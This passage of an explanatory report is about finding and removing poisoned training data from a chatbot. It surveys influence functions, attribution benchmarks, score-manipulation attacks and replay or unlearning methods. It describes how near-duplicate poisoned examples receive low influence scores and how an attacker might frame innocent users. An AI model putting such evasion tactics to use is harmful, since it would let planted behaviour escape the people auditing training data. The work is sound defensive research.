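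Rewriting is closer to patching than to replay, because it adds new content to the training data. It also makes false alarms more harmful. If the company wrongly deletes a harmless conversation about medicine, it loses one example, but if it replaces the answer with a refusal, it trains the chatbot not to talk about medicine. Swapping the labels of a preference pair carries a similar risk, because a wrongly flagged pair then trains the model to prefer the worse answer. Both repairs make the most sense when a person has checked the examples, or when nearly all the flagged examples are of one obviously wrong kind.

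Luo and colleagues also rewrote the answers in the refusal-related examples to comply with the requests, which made the model less safe. Its score on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 0.841 to 0.416. Rewriting the same number of random examples lowered the score to 0.631.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Removal works when the rest of the data would not produce the behaviour by itself. Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems did not increase refusal. When they added the top-ranked 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data, refusal came back, at a higher level than in the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. The top-ranked examples were therefore enough to produce refusal, and removing them reduced it. Similarly, the 6,000 ordinary conversations in the financial mixture did not cause any misalignment when used alone.

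The starting checkpoint matters for the same reason. Rosser and Lee took answers from AllenAI's finished model, cut them off just before a habit appeared and had the mid-trained checkpoint continue them. The checkpoint showed most of the same habits, so they were already there for fine-tuning to bring out. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings. Similarly, the OLMo 2 checkpoint from before preference training almost never complied with the harmful requests, so the preference pairs were the only plausible cause of the later compliance.

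Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering failed to remove the behaviour. When Rosser and Lee started instead from a checkpoint before mid-training, removing 10% of the data did reduce it somewhat. Perhaps the mid-trained checkpoint was already so close to validating feelings that a few remaining examples were enough to produce the behaviour. That would resemble the patch attacks on image classifiers, where a hundred remaining poisoned examples kept the attack working, but nobody has tested this explanation.

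The result also depends on how much data is removed and how it is ranked. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of the data using EK-FAC and found no reliable effect on refusal, whereas Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by removing 10% or more, with the best results from probes and LLM judges. EK-FAC was also the weakest method on the financial mixture, so the failure to change refusal by deletion may have more to do with how the examples were selected than with the behaviour itself. However, removing only 0.8% of the pairs, selected by an LLM judge, halved the fault in OLMo 2, probably because each of those pairs directly contrasted complying with refusing.

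On untampered data, the clearest successes all concern refusing or complying with harmful requests. This behaviour is visible in the training examples, so an LLM judge or a probe can recognise it, and a wrong example is wrong on its own. The same methods may not work for vaguer faults such as sycophancy or poor judgement.

The company can first run two tests on its day-11 checkpoint that take less compute than ranking the examples. It can give the checkpoint the opening words of several harmful answers and see whether it completes them in the same way. It can also train the checkpoint on a slice of the later data that is unrelated to the harm, such as conversations about programming. If the behaviour appears in either test, removing 300 examples is unlikely to eliminate it, and even the full revert may leave a model that is prone to the same behaviour after its next update. If the checkpoint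 shows no knowledge of the made-up animal, and training on programming conversations doesn't introduce any, the cause must lie in particular examples, and searching for them has a reasonable chance of success.

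## How far can the scores be trusted on large models and against attackers?

Even when a few hundred examples did cause the harm, the scores may rank other examples above them. Researchers have questioned the reliability of influence functions on neural networks for years. Better methods have resolved some of their objections, but others still apply to models the size of a commercial chatbot.

### The doubts of 2020 to 2024

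In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with the effects of retraining in networks of increasing size. They removed one high-scoring training example at a time, trained the finished model a little further without it, and measured how much the loss on a test input changed. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and 0.51 without it. The correlation was lower in wider and deeper networks. In a network with 25.5 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

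The retraining partly caused that last result. When Basu and colleagues trained the large network a little longer on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Removing a single training image could hardly change the loss that much, so they were comparing the scores mostly with noise. They suggested testing groups of examples instead, as the linear datamodeling score does.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Two are real errors, namely the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse of the Hessian. The other three arise because retraining is the wrong comparison:

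- A network retrained from scratch may settle at a different low point of the loss.
- Damping holds the weights near their old values, which retraining does not do.
- A model that had not finished training keeps improving during retraining, whichever example is missing.

These three made up most of the mismatch in every neural network they tested. They concluded that influence functions approximate something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θ_s are the weights of the finished model, the PBRF gives these weights:

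$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2 \right]$$

D_i measures how far the model's output on training example i is from the finished model's output. With squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. Setting ε to −1/n removes z, as before. The PBRF therefore describes a model that loses what it learned from z but keeps its other outputs and its weights close to their old values.

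The team deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image networks. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, while their correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99. This supports using the scores to find the examples that the current weights depend on. It gives less support for using them for replay, because the PBRF is more like a small edit to the day-30 chatbot than like 19 days of training without the suspects.

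*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the PBRF as its target and applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

Rankings can still be poor when the target is better defined. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open chatbots, each with 7 billion weights, on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. They used harmful answers as queries and checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. When half the data was harmful, three gradient methods each succeeded on Llama 2 in at least 92% of cases. When 8% was harmful, they succeeded in 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of cases, no better than picking at random,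 while comparing activations succeeded in 97.7% of cases.

Activation similarity was worse at finding the rest of the harmful examples. With an 8% share, its top 20 contained about half of them for Llama 2 and only 16% for the other model, Mistral. A company that wants to remove all 300 corrupt examples needs high recall, and the near-perfect figure for the top-ranked example is little evidence of that.

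Li, Zhao and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure of the gradient methods, including that changes in the weights do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This argument is weak because distance ignores direction. The two resulting models were 0.18 apart, which is what two moves of 0.13 at right angles would produce, and an influence function is supposed to detect that difference in direction through the query's gradient.

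Another explanation is that the loss is nearly flat in most directions, so damping reduces the inverse Hessian to roughly a constant scaling and the correction for curvature disappears. This matters only if the gradients lie in the flat directions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found that the query's gradient in a small regression task lay almost entirely in the curved directions. Nobody has settled whether this also holds for large language models.

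Later work addressed several of the original problems. SOURCE and MAGIC allow for unfinished training, and EK-FAC represents the curvature better than the methods in the 2024 test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, with long enough training and shrinking step sizes, unrolling converges towards the influence function even when the loss has many low points. The proof assumes that training settles into one of these points fast enough, which may not happen with large chatbots.

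### How the methods compare with simpler ones

The benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simple methods often matched or beat attribution. In one test of choosing fine-tuning data for a general knowledge exam, random selection scored 60.2%, LESS scored 60.0%, and a weighted form of activation similarity scored 62.4%.

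For the safety task, the team hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. A second version added look-alikes, in which the user asks for something harmful and the model refuses. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others. A random ranking would score below 0.01. The last four rows use Llama models with 8 billion or 1 billion weights.

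| Ranking | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Activation similarity, 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity, 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Activation similarity had the best score without look-alikes, but adding them lowered its score far more than the classifiers' scores. The attribution methods misidentified many refusals as unsafe answers because the two are similar in style. A company whose logs are full of refusals should expect scores like those in the second column. Methods that compare only the direction of two gradients did better than those that also use their length, which suggests that a few examples with large gradients can distort a ranking.

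Attribution was more useful for tracing facts. The team changed names in the training data, such as Microsoft to Google, so that a keyword search could no longer find a claim's source by matching words. With a 1-billion-weight model, LESS placed 50% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 30.5% for keyword search. With the 8-billion-weight model, gradient and activation similarity both reached about 63%, while keyword search reached 31%. The planted claim about the "wag" is easy to find by keyword once the company knows the word. Attribution is more likely to be worth using when the harmful answers share few words with their source.

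In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and trained one GPT-2-type model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed the property. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences were the likely cause of the difference. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item came from the removed set.

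The results depended on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples showed the relevant rule. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35% in a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

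Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. These sentences may well have helped the model learn the fact. But deleting everything with a high score would remove a lot of harmless text about Paris, so a company should read a sample of the flagged examples before removing them.

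Removing the direct evidence also lowered accuracy only slightly on facts that appeared in the openly licensed text, from 18.8% to 15.1%. Perhaps the models could guess many of these answers from related sentences, but there is less to guess from when the fact is about a made-up animal. The experiment used small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and one random seed. The results may differ for larger models, but earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues review doesn't justify much more confidence. In 2025, Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and the top 500 documents included support for a fact only 30 to 55% of the time.

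### The same data can produce different models

Two training runs on identical data give different models, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the range of models that training could produce. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is a valid test but far too noisy.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that the loss on the harmful answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and that removing one example changes its average by δ. To distinguish that change from chance, the company would need about this many runs with the example, and as many without it:

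$$N \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If δ is a hundredth of σ, N is 80,000. If the company removes all 300 corrupt examples and their effects add up, the change is 3σ, and one run of each kind would often be enough. So the company can test a group of examples even where nobody could confirm the score of a single one.

The average prediction can also hide an important effect of removing data. In a small artificial example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal changed the average prediction most, and another whose removal barely changed the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. A chatbot might similarly be harmless after most training runs and harmful after a few. The company should therefore repeat the training from day 11 at least once with *all* the data. If the harm does not appear, a later run without the suspect data could be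 harmless by chance rather than because that data was removed.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), like *RL-IF*, also counts how an example changes the data that the model learns from later.

### Why duplicates receive low scores

Influence functions share a weakness of leave-one-out scores: when an attacker plants many near-identical examples, each one looks unimportant. To see how strong the effect is, take a model with one weight, θ. Suppose k copies of a planted example pull θ towards 1, while everything else pulls it towards 0 with strength c. The total loss is:

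$$\frac{k}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \frac{c}{2}\theta^2$$

The best θ is k/(k + c). Each copy then has a gradient of −c/(k + c), which is small when k is large because the model already fits the copies well. The Hessian is k + c, which is large because the copies hold the weight in place. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives the predicted change from removing one copy:

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{c}{(k+c)^2}$$

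With c = 1, a single planted example gets a predicted effect of −0.25. With 300 copies, each gets about −0.00001, so a harmless example that appears once could easily outrank every one of them. The predicted effects of all 300 copies add up to only −0.003, but removing them all would lower θ from 0.997 to 0.

The company can reduce this problem by computing gradients at the day-11 checkpoint, before the model had learned from any of the copies. In the example, θ is then 0 and every copy has a gradient of −1, however many there are. The company can also cluster similar examples and score each cluster as a unit. The calculation shows that summing the individual scores is not enough. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges group estimates against the full PBRF response to changing the whole group's weight.

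### Choosing what to trace

Score quality also depends on the query. For one small image network, Basu and colleagues found that the scores' rank correlation with retraining ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending only on the test image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that, for a simple network, the more numbers the input contains, the more a small change to a query can alter its influence scores. This is another reason for the company to use several harmful answers instead of one.

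Pan and colleagues found that the harmless words in a long answer can also outweigh the harmful ones. This may be why one gradient method ranked a harmless answer about recycling paper highest when Li, Zhao and colleagues traced an answer that gave instructions for insider trading. Activation similarity ranked instructions for identity theft highest.

Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the scores for a second, nearly identical query. For the company, let q be the harmful answer and q′ the same answer with the false claim corrected. The contrast for a training example z is:

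$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, q) - \mathcal{I}(z, q')$$

Under the sign convention used earlier, the most suspect examples have the most negative contrast. An example that only shares the subject or layout of the answer affects both queries about equally, so its score should mostly cancel. In the grammar tests, the contrast made little difference for two of the four rules and was essential for the other two. Using the contrast requires knowing which part of the answer is wrong, which is easy for a planted fact and hard for a vague fault such as poor judgement.

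### What scoring costs at the scale of a large service

Suppose a service has a thousand times as much traffic as the running example, with 10 million new training examples a day, or 190 million since day 11. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full gradients for these examples would take up more than 5 million terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers would reduce this to about 3 terabytes, which is manageable.

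Computing the gradients takes the most resources. Each example's gradient requires one forward and one backward pass, the same work as training on that example once. If the service trained on each example once, scoring all of them takes about as much computation as repeating the 19 days of training. K-FAC uses one pass over the data to estimate the curvature and another to compute the scores. EK-FAC's correction adds a third pass, although a developer can estimate the curvature from a sample of the data. Activation methods need only the forward pass, which is roughly a third of the work.

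Using attribution instead of replay therefore still takes a lot of computation when the company scores everything. In the data selection tests by Jiao and colleagues, gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection. They left EK-FAC out of the tests on the 8-billion-weight model because it did not scale to that size in their setup.

Filtering by time or account before scoring greatly reduces the computing time. The hours in the table are based on the speeds that Kowal and colleagues measured for two of their methods, assuming that the logs narrow the search first to days 12 to 14, and then to a group of suspicious accounts that supplied 1% of the data on those days. A service could divide the work among many machines, but a larger model would require more computation.

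| Examples to score | Vector filter | Concept Influence |
|---|---|---|
| All 190 million since day 11 | 3,000 hours | 62,000 hours |
| 30 million from days 12 to 14 | 475 hours | 9,750 hours |
| 300,000 from suspicious accounts | 5 hours | 98 hours |

Filtering first also improves precision. If the attacker planted 300 examples among the 190 million, a method that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would produce 1.9 million false alarms. Applied only to the 300,000 examples from suspicious accounts, it would produce about 3,000. But the filter may exclude some of the corrupt examples, for instance because the attack began earlier than investigators inferred from the logs. Attribution can't find those examples because they are never scored.

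Research teams usually limit the computation by scoring a random sample. Ruis and colleagues did this with their 35-billion-weight model. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million sentences, in a project that took 1,730 GPU-hours in total, including model training and failed runs. Sampling works for studying what kinds of text influence a model, but not for finding a few hundred planted examples. A random 5 million of the service's 190 million examples would contain only about eight of the 300 planted ones.

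### Manipulated scores and innocent users

People have a reason to manipulate attribution scores when decisions depend on them. Most research on this concerns schemes that pay people for data according to its influence. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested two attacks by contributors who want more money in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024). In the first, the attacker knows roughly what kind of data the developer uses and trains substitute models to work out which altered examples would score highly. This increased the attacker's payment by at least 200%. The second attack exploits the fact that many attribution methods tend to score unusual examples highly, and it increased the payment by 185% to 643%. The tests covered image classification and text generation.

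*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes attacks that change the scores of chosen examples and attacks that distort scores generally to make a later model less fair. Attribution scores are therefore not safe to use as evidence against someone who has prepared for their use.

Unlike a contributor who wants to be paid, a poisoner wants the planted examples to score low while still influencing the harmful answer, since the attack fails otherwise. That may be harder than inflating a score, although near-duplicates already partly achieve it against influence functions. The poisoner cannot edit other users' conversations, but could also try to make them look responsible by choosing a subject that many innocent users discuss, so that their examples resemble the planted ones. The look-alikes in *DATE-LM* caused this kind of error without any attacker.

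With so many innocent users, even a low error rate is likely to produce false accusations. Suppose the 190,000 examples in the running example came from 20,000 accounts, five of which belonged to the attacker. A method that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, the rate Rose and colleagues used to set their cut-off, would flag about 20 of them. Even if it caught all five of the attacker's accounts, four out of five flagged accounts would be innocent. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of this sort of "unwarranted blame" as an ethical risk.

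Several defences follow from the results above, but they need testing against attackers who know about them. Comparing only the direction of gradients, as UTrace does, removes the advantage of a large gradient. Combining methods that use different information, such as an activation method and a text classifier, forces the attacker to fool both. The company can also keep its queries and scores private, so an attacker cannot use them to adjust the planted examples until they pass.

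The most convincing check is for the company to train the day-11 checkpoint on ordinary data plus the examples from the flagged accounts, and compare the result with a run that uses the same number of examples from similar accounts. If only the first chatbot repeats the false claim, the flagged data can cause the harm. This test should clear a user whose conversations merely resemble the planted ones, provided the company tests that user's data separately from the attacker's. But if each account has only a few examples, an attacker's data might also be too weak to reproduce the harm alone.

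Even a positive result does not show that the account's owner meant harm. They may have copied a prompt from a website without knowing what it would teach the chatbot, or given a thumbs-up to a false answer because it sounded right. Attribution can at best connect a piece of data to a behaviour. The company would need other evidence, such as login records or signs of coordination between accounts, to establish who was behind it.

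## What does it take to retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the suspect examples?

A company with a list of suspect examples can remove their effect by replay, which means returning to a clean checkpoint and repeating the later training without them. Replay requires the checkpoint, the later data and enough computing power to train on that data again. The amount of computing depends mostly on when the earliest suspect example entered training, and very little on how many suspect examples there are.

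### The procedure and the log it needs

Replay has four steps:

1. Find the update steps that used a suspect example, and pick the earliest.
2. Load the last checkpoint from before that step, including the optimizer's state.
3. Repeat all the later steps, leaving out the suspects.
4. Test the new model for the harmful behaviour and for its general abilities.

In the running example, the earliest corrupt example is in day 12's data. The company therefore loads the day-11 checkpoint and repeats 19 of the 30 days, or 63% of the training.

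Abdullah X built a system that retrains from an earlier checkpoint without the suspect examples, so that every number in the new model's weights and optimizer state matches a target specified in advance. The developer has to start keeping a log before anything goes wrong. For each small group of examples that the computer processes together, the system writes a 32-byte record. The record contains the random seed, learning rate, update step number, group size, a marker for the last group before an update, and error-detection codes. A separate list gives the example identifiers in order.

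The log takes up very little space, so nearly all the storage goes on checkpoints. For a model with 2.8 billion weights and 20,256 training examples, the records and the list came to 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes. At the same rate, a log of the company's 190,000 examples since day 11 would need less than 40 megabytes.

### Several models fit the description

Suppose a batch of 64 examples on day 12 contains two suspects. The company could replace them with dummy text that has no weight in the loss, run the batch with only the other 62 examples, or move later examples forward to fill the gaps, which changes every batch from then on. All three runs train on the same remaining data but end with different weights, so "the model trained without these examples" could refer to any of them.

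Abdullah X leaves the suspect examples' places in each batch empty. The loss must then be a sum over examples, because with an average, removing two examples from a batch of 64 would give the other 62 slightly more weight. The system must also skip any update that contains only suspect examples, because the optimizer would otherwise still move the weights using its running averages from earlier batches.

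The table shows four deletions from a model with 160 million weights, trained for 1,266 steps with a checkpoint every 250 steps. The last two columns show how far the final weights are from those of the run that kept the places.

| Examples removed | Position in training | Share of steps repeated | Distance with smaller batches | Distance with refilled batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
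| 203 | Middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203 | Late | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013 | Scattered | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

These distances show that the models differ, but not which one is better. With smaller batches, the distance was about as large for 20 early examples as for 1,013 scattered ones, presumably because tiny numerical differences grow over a long run.

If the company used MAGIC to find the suspect examples, it has a reason to keep the remaining examples in their original places in the training order, because MAGIC's scores apply to one specific run and may be inaccurate for a reshuffled one.

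A company that only wants a harmless and useful chatbot can accept any of the three models. Even without a log, it can load the day-11 checkpoint, shuffle the remaining data and train on it. The log mainly helps with checking. If the company replays one day with nothing removed and gets different weights from the ones it saved, its records are incomplete or its software has changed.

Exact replay also rules out a different shuffle or seed as the reason the harm disappeared. But removing any 300 examples might change a run enough to affect the model's behaviour, so a second replay that removes 300 random harmless examples would be a useful control.

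### What the exact replays established

Abdullah X tested exact replay on three open language models. For each one, he computed the target in a separate run that gave the unwanted examples zero weight. He then replayed the training on a copy of the dataset with those examples deleted. The weights and optimizer state from the two runs matched bit for bit every time. The largest test removed 1,013 of the 20,256 examples used to train the 2.8-billion-weight model. Another removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors from the fine-tuning data of a model with about 1 billion weights. But the target runs and the replays shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have gone unnoticed.

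Every run used a single GPU with fixed software settings. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Developers train large chatbots on many GPUs, which have to combine their results, and no one has yet demonstrated exact replay in that setting. Each replay also handled only one deletion request. Abdullah X did not test a series of requests on the same model, which a company that keeps training on data from users might need.

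The tests also did not show that replay changes behaviour. In the test with invented authors, the model's scores on questions about the 400 deleted examples had almost the same distribution before and after the deletion, with a maximum gap of 1.5 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. The model may never have learned much about those authors, because the learning rate was very low, but there was no measurement from before the fine-tuning to check this. Replay guarantees that the deleted examples no longer contribute directly to the weights, but if they did not cause the harm, it will remain.

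### Why scattered suspects force a nearly full repeat

Suppose a training run uses T examples, one after another, and m of them are suspects at random positions. The suspects divide the other T − m examples into m + 1 gaps: one before the first suspect, one after the last, and the rest in between. On average the gaps are equally long, so the expected position of the first suspect is:

$$\mathbb{E}[K_{\min}] = \frac{T-m}{m+1} + 1 = \frac{T+1}{m+1}$$

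Even if the developer has a checkpoint from immediately before that position, the expected share of the run to repeat is:

$$\frac{T - \mathbb{E}[K_{\min}] + 1}{T} = \frac{(T+1)\,m}{T\,(m+1)} \approx \frac{m}{m+1}$$

That is 50% for one suspect, 95.2% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. In the test on the 2.8-billion-weight model, the deleted examples were scattered, and replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The late deletion in the table also removed 203 examples, but they were close together near the end, so Abdullah X could start from the checkpoint at step 750 and repeat only 40.8% of the steps.

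If the company's 300 corrupt examples had been scattered over all 30 days, it would expect to repeat 99.7% of the training. False alarms can have the same effect. Suppose attribution finds the 300 examples from days 12 to 14 but also flags 20 harmless ones scattered over the month. On average, the first false alarm will fall on day 2, so removing everything on the list would mean repeating almost the whole month. The retraining from before day 12 would remove only a few harmless conversations. Unless other evidence suggests that the attack started earlier, the company should ignore isolated flags from before day 12.

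By contrast, removing more suspects from after day 11 takes no extra computing and slightly reduces the training, because the company is going to repeat those 19 days anyway. It can therefore use a long, imprecise list for that period, as long as it doesn't need the harmless examples on the list. Detecting the harm earlier would save much more computing. If the company had noticed it after day 15's update, it would have had to repeat only four days.

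### Training separate models on separate data

A developer can reduce how much training must be repeated by designing it so that each example affects only part of the system. The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), from *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). SISA divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. Within a shard, the data arrive in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each one. To delete an example, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the checkpoint saved before the slice containing the example.

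Bourtoule and colleagues calculated how much sharding saves when the deletions are scattered. With S shards and K deletions, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. If there are N examples in total, the untouched shards hold N(1 − 1/S)^K of them on average. Subtracting these and the K deleted examples from the total gives the number of examples that the developer can expect to retrain on:

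$$N - K - N\left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

If examples are assigned at random to 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data, 20 deletions on about 64%, and 60 on about 95%. The company's 300 corrupt examples would almost certainly reach every shard, so it should assign examples by account instead. If five accounts supplied all 300, at most five of the 20 models would need repair. With daily checkpoints for each model, the company would repeat 19 of the 30 days of training for those five models, or about 16% of the original training.

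The loss of accuracy depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's top five answers) fell by about 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each class. When Bourtoule and colleagues instead took a model already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, which is closer to fine-tuning a chatbot, accuracy for the top answer fell by only about 4 points.

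But 20 chatbot models can't simply vote on a paragraph. The company would have to combine their predictions for each next word, which means running all 20 for every answer. Each slice also needs its own checkpoint, so storage grows with the number of slices. Adapters would save storage, but the extra computing would continue for as long as the chatbot was in use. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests and explicitly excluded poisoning, arguing that repairing a poisoned model does not need such a strict guarantee.

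### Adapters that the developer can switch off

S3T avoids immediate retraining. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, combined SISA's shards with LoRA adapters that learn from the slices in sequence. The adapters in the model's top layers train on slice 1. The adapters in the layers below them then train on slices 1 and 2 while the top ones stay frozen, and so on down the model. If a bad example turns up in slice 3, the developer switches off the adapters that trained on slice 3 and all the adapters trained after them, leaving only adapters that the example never affected.

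If the slices were trained only in date order, switching off the corrupted slice would also switch off every later one, which is no better than a full revert. S3T therefore trains several copies of the adapters, each with the slices in a different order. Suppose the company divides its month into four slices and the attack falls in the second. The copy trained in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 loses only slice 2, so the company keeps about three-quarters of its data without retraining.

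Preparing four such orders takes extra computing in advance. One sequence of four slices takes about 63% as much training as ordinary fine-tuning, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method of estimation, so four orders take about two and a half times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The adapters need only modest storage. For a 1.2-gigabyte image model with five shards, the adapters for one order took 0.21 gigabytes and those for six took 1.26. The system could handle about 66 deletion requests on average before it had to start again with one order, and about 124 with six.

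A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights lost little accuracy when fine-tuned with four slices, scoring 51.6% on a general knowledge test, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In an image test with 1,000 deletion requests, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to handle the deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long.

S3T is difficult to use for a chatbot that learns daily, because training in different orders can't begin until all the slices exist. The company's third slice doesn't exist until the second half of the month, so the company would have to keep training new copies as data arrived. The number of slices is also limited, because each needs enough layers to train. In a test on a smaller language model, giving each slice only one layer worked poorly, so 30 daily slices are probably unrealistic in a model with about 30 layers. If every slice contains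 corrupt examples, S3T can't keep any of the layers trained on them.

### Starting from a checkpoint that is not clean

Replay normally needs a checkpoint from before the first suspect example. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, showed that a developer can start from a later checkpoint, which the unwanted data have already affected, and still get a mathematical guarantee. Their method trains from that checkpoint on the remaining data for K steps, then adds random noise to the weights. The guarantee is that the resulting model is statistically hard to distinguish from one that went through the same procedure without the unwanted data.

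If the original run had T steps and the developer removes m of n examples, the noise needs a standard deviation of:

$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{L\,n\,\epsilon}$$

G limits the size of any example's gradient, L limits how quickly gradients can change, and smaller values of ε and δ mean a stricter guarantee. The function h(K) falls to zero as K approaches T, so going further back takes more computation but needs less noise. At K = T, the method is ordinary retraining with no noise.

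Mu and Klabjan tested this on a small network for hospital records and on ResNet-18, trained to classify celebrities' faces as male or female. They removed 1 to 2% of the data, chosen by patient or celebrity. In the face test, they added the same amount of noise however far back they restarted training. The score on new images (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.984 to 0.948 when they repeated the last 7 to 10% of training, and to 0.953 when they repeated 74%. Full retraining kept it at 0.984. On the hospital records, none of these choices changed the scores much.

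They count a lower score on the deleted faces as better unlearning, and by that measure their method beat full retraining, with 0.900 against 0.946 at the longest rewind. But retraining without the faces gives the correct target, so a score below it suggests that the noise also damaged the model's general ability.

The method needs only one checkpoint, which the developer can either store or reconstruct by mathematically undoing the last training steps. But the proof assumes that every update uses the whole dataset, while a chatbot's updates use small batches in a particular order. The experiments also tested privacy, not planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive a long period of clean training, so restarting the company's chatbot from day 20 might well leave the false claim in place.

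### Estimating the updates instead of repeating them

Another way to save computation is to estimate most of the repeated updates instead of computing them. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) does this for federated learning, where a central server combines the participants' updates. Once the server has identified the malicious participants, retraining from the beginning without them would put a heavy burden on the remaining participants' phones and other devices.

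FedRecover instead relies on stored copies of the shared model and of every participant's update from each round. The server can't simply add up the honest updates again, because the participants computed them on the poisoned model. If w̄ is the poisoned model in a given round, ŵ is the recovering model in the same round and ḡ is an honest participant's stored update, the server estimates the new update as:

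$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + \tilde{H}(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

The server derives H̃, an approximation of the curvature of that participant's loss, from recent rounds with exact updates. The correction is larger when the two models are further apart.

Errors would build up if the server used only estimates, so it requests exact updates from participants in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the regular requests total about 222, or 11% of the work. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1% with a 7% error rate on ordinary images, the same as retraining from scratch, and saved the participants 88% of the work on average.

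Cao and colleagues tested only small networks, and their proof that the estimates stay close to full retraining assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so it is unknown whether the estimates would be accurate enough for language models. Storage would also be a serious problem for a large chatbot. One update to a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, so storing both the model and one combined update at each of the nearly 3,000 steps since day 11 would take about 170 terabytes. The same history for a 35-megabyte adapter would take about 210 gigabytes.

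### When later conversations carry the harm forward

The remaining data, treated as clean so far, may also be corrupt if the chatbot learns from its users. From day 13 onwards, the company's users were talking to a chatbot that had already trained on corrupt examples. Suppose it told a user that a "wag" is an African animal, and the user believed it and gave a thumbs-up. That conversation would become a new training example for the same false claim. Because it came from an innocent user, it would not be among the original 300 examples or connected to the attacker's accounts.

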